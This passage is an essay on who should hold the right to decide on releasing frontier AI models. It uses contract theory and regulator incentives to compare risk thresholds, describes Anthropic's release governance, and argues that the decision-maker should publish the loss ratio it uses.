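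Grossman and Hart's principle maximises only the joint profit of the parties to a contract, so it does not count harm to outsiders. For release decisions, it seems to favour the developer, whose work on tests and safeguards is hard for anyone else to specify. But a developer that bears only part of the harm from a bad release would accept far more danger than society would, as in the earlier example, where the developer's limit was 9% and society's was 1%.

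Giving the decision to a regulator could create the opposite problem. Suppose the regulator takes the full blame for a bad release but only a tenth of the blame for a needless delay. Its limit would be about 0.1%, and it would hold back many models that society would want released. A more balanced arrangement would let the developer delay a release on its own but require an outside body's consent for a release above some level of risk. That body would still need to answer for needless delays as well as for disasters.

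Whoever has the formal right to decide also needs information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole that separates the right to decide from the practical ability to do so. A board that knows only what the chief executive tells it has the right but not the practical ability. But if a board often overrules its safety team, the team may put less work into its investigations because its findings are less likely to affect the decision.

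At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, though the cases described earlier also need approval from the board and the trust. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review, but the reviewers can only comment. Anthropic recommends going further for the industry as a whole and having third parties decide whether each developer's safety argument is good enough.

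One objection to assigning someone the right to decide is that it moves the loss function into that person's head. She will still act as if she had a loss ratio, but the public may never learn what it is. She can also change it after seeing the results, which fixing the loss was supposed to prevent. I think this objection is correct. Assigning the right to decide settles whose loss function counts, but that person still has to choose one.

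People can still limit her discretion without agreeing on a single ratio, for example by agreeing in advance that any ratio from 50 to 1,000 is reasonable. She would then have to delay if the probability of danger was above about 2%, and nobody could reasonably object to a release if it was below about 0.1%. Between those limits she would decide, and she would have to publish the ratio she used and her reasons. If her ratio fell whenever the safety team's estimate of danger rose, that would be a good reason to give the decision to someone else.
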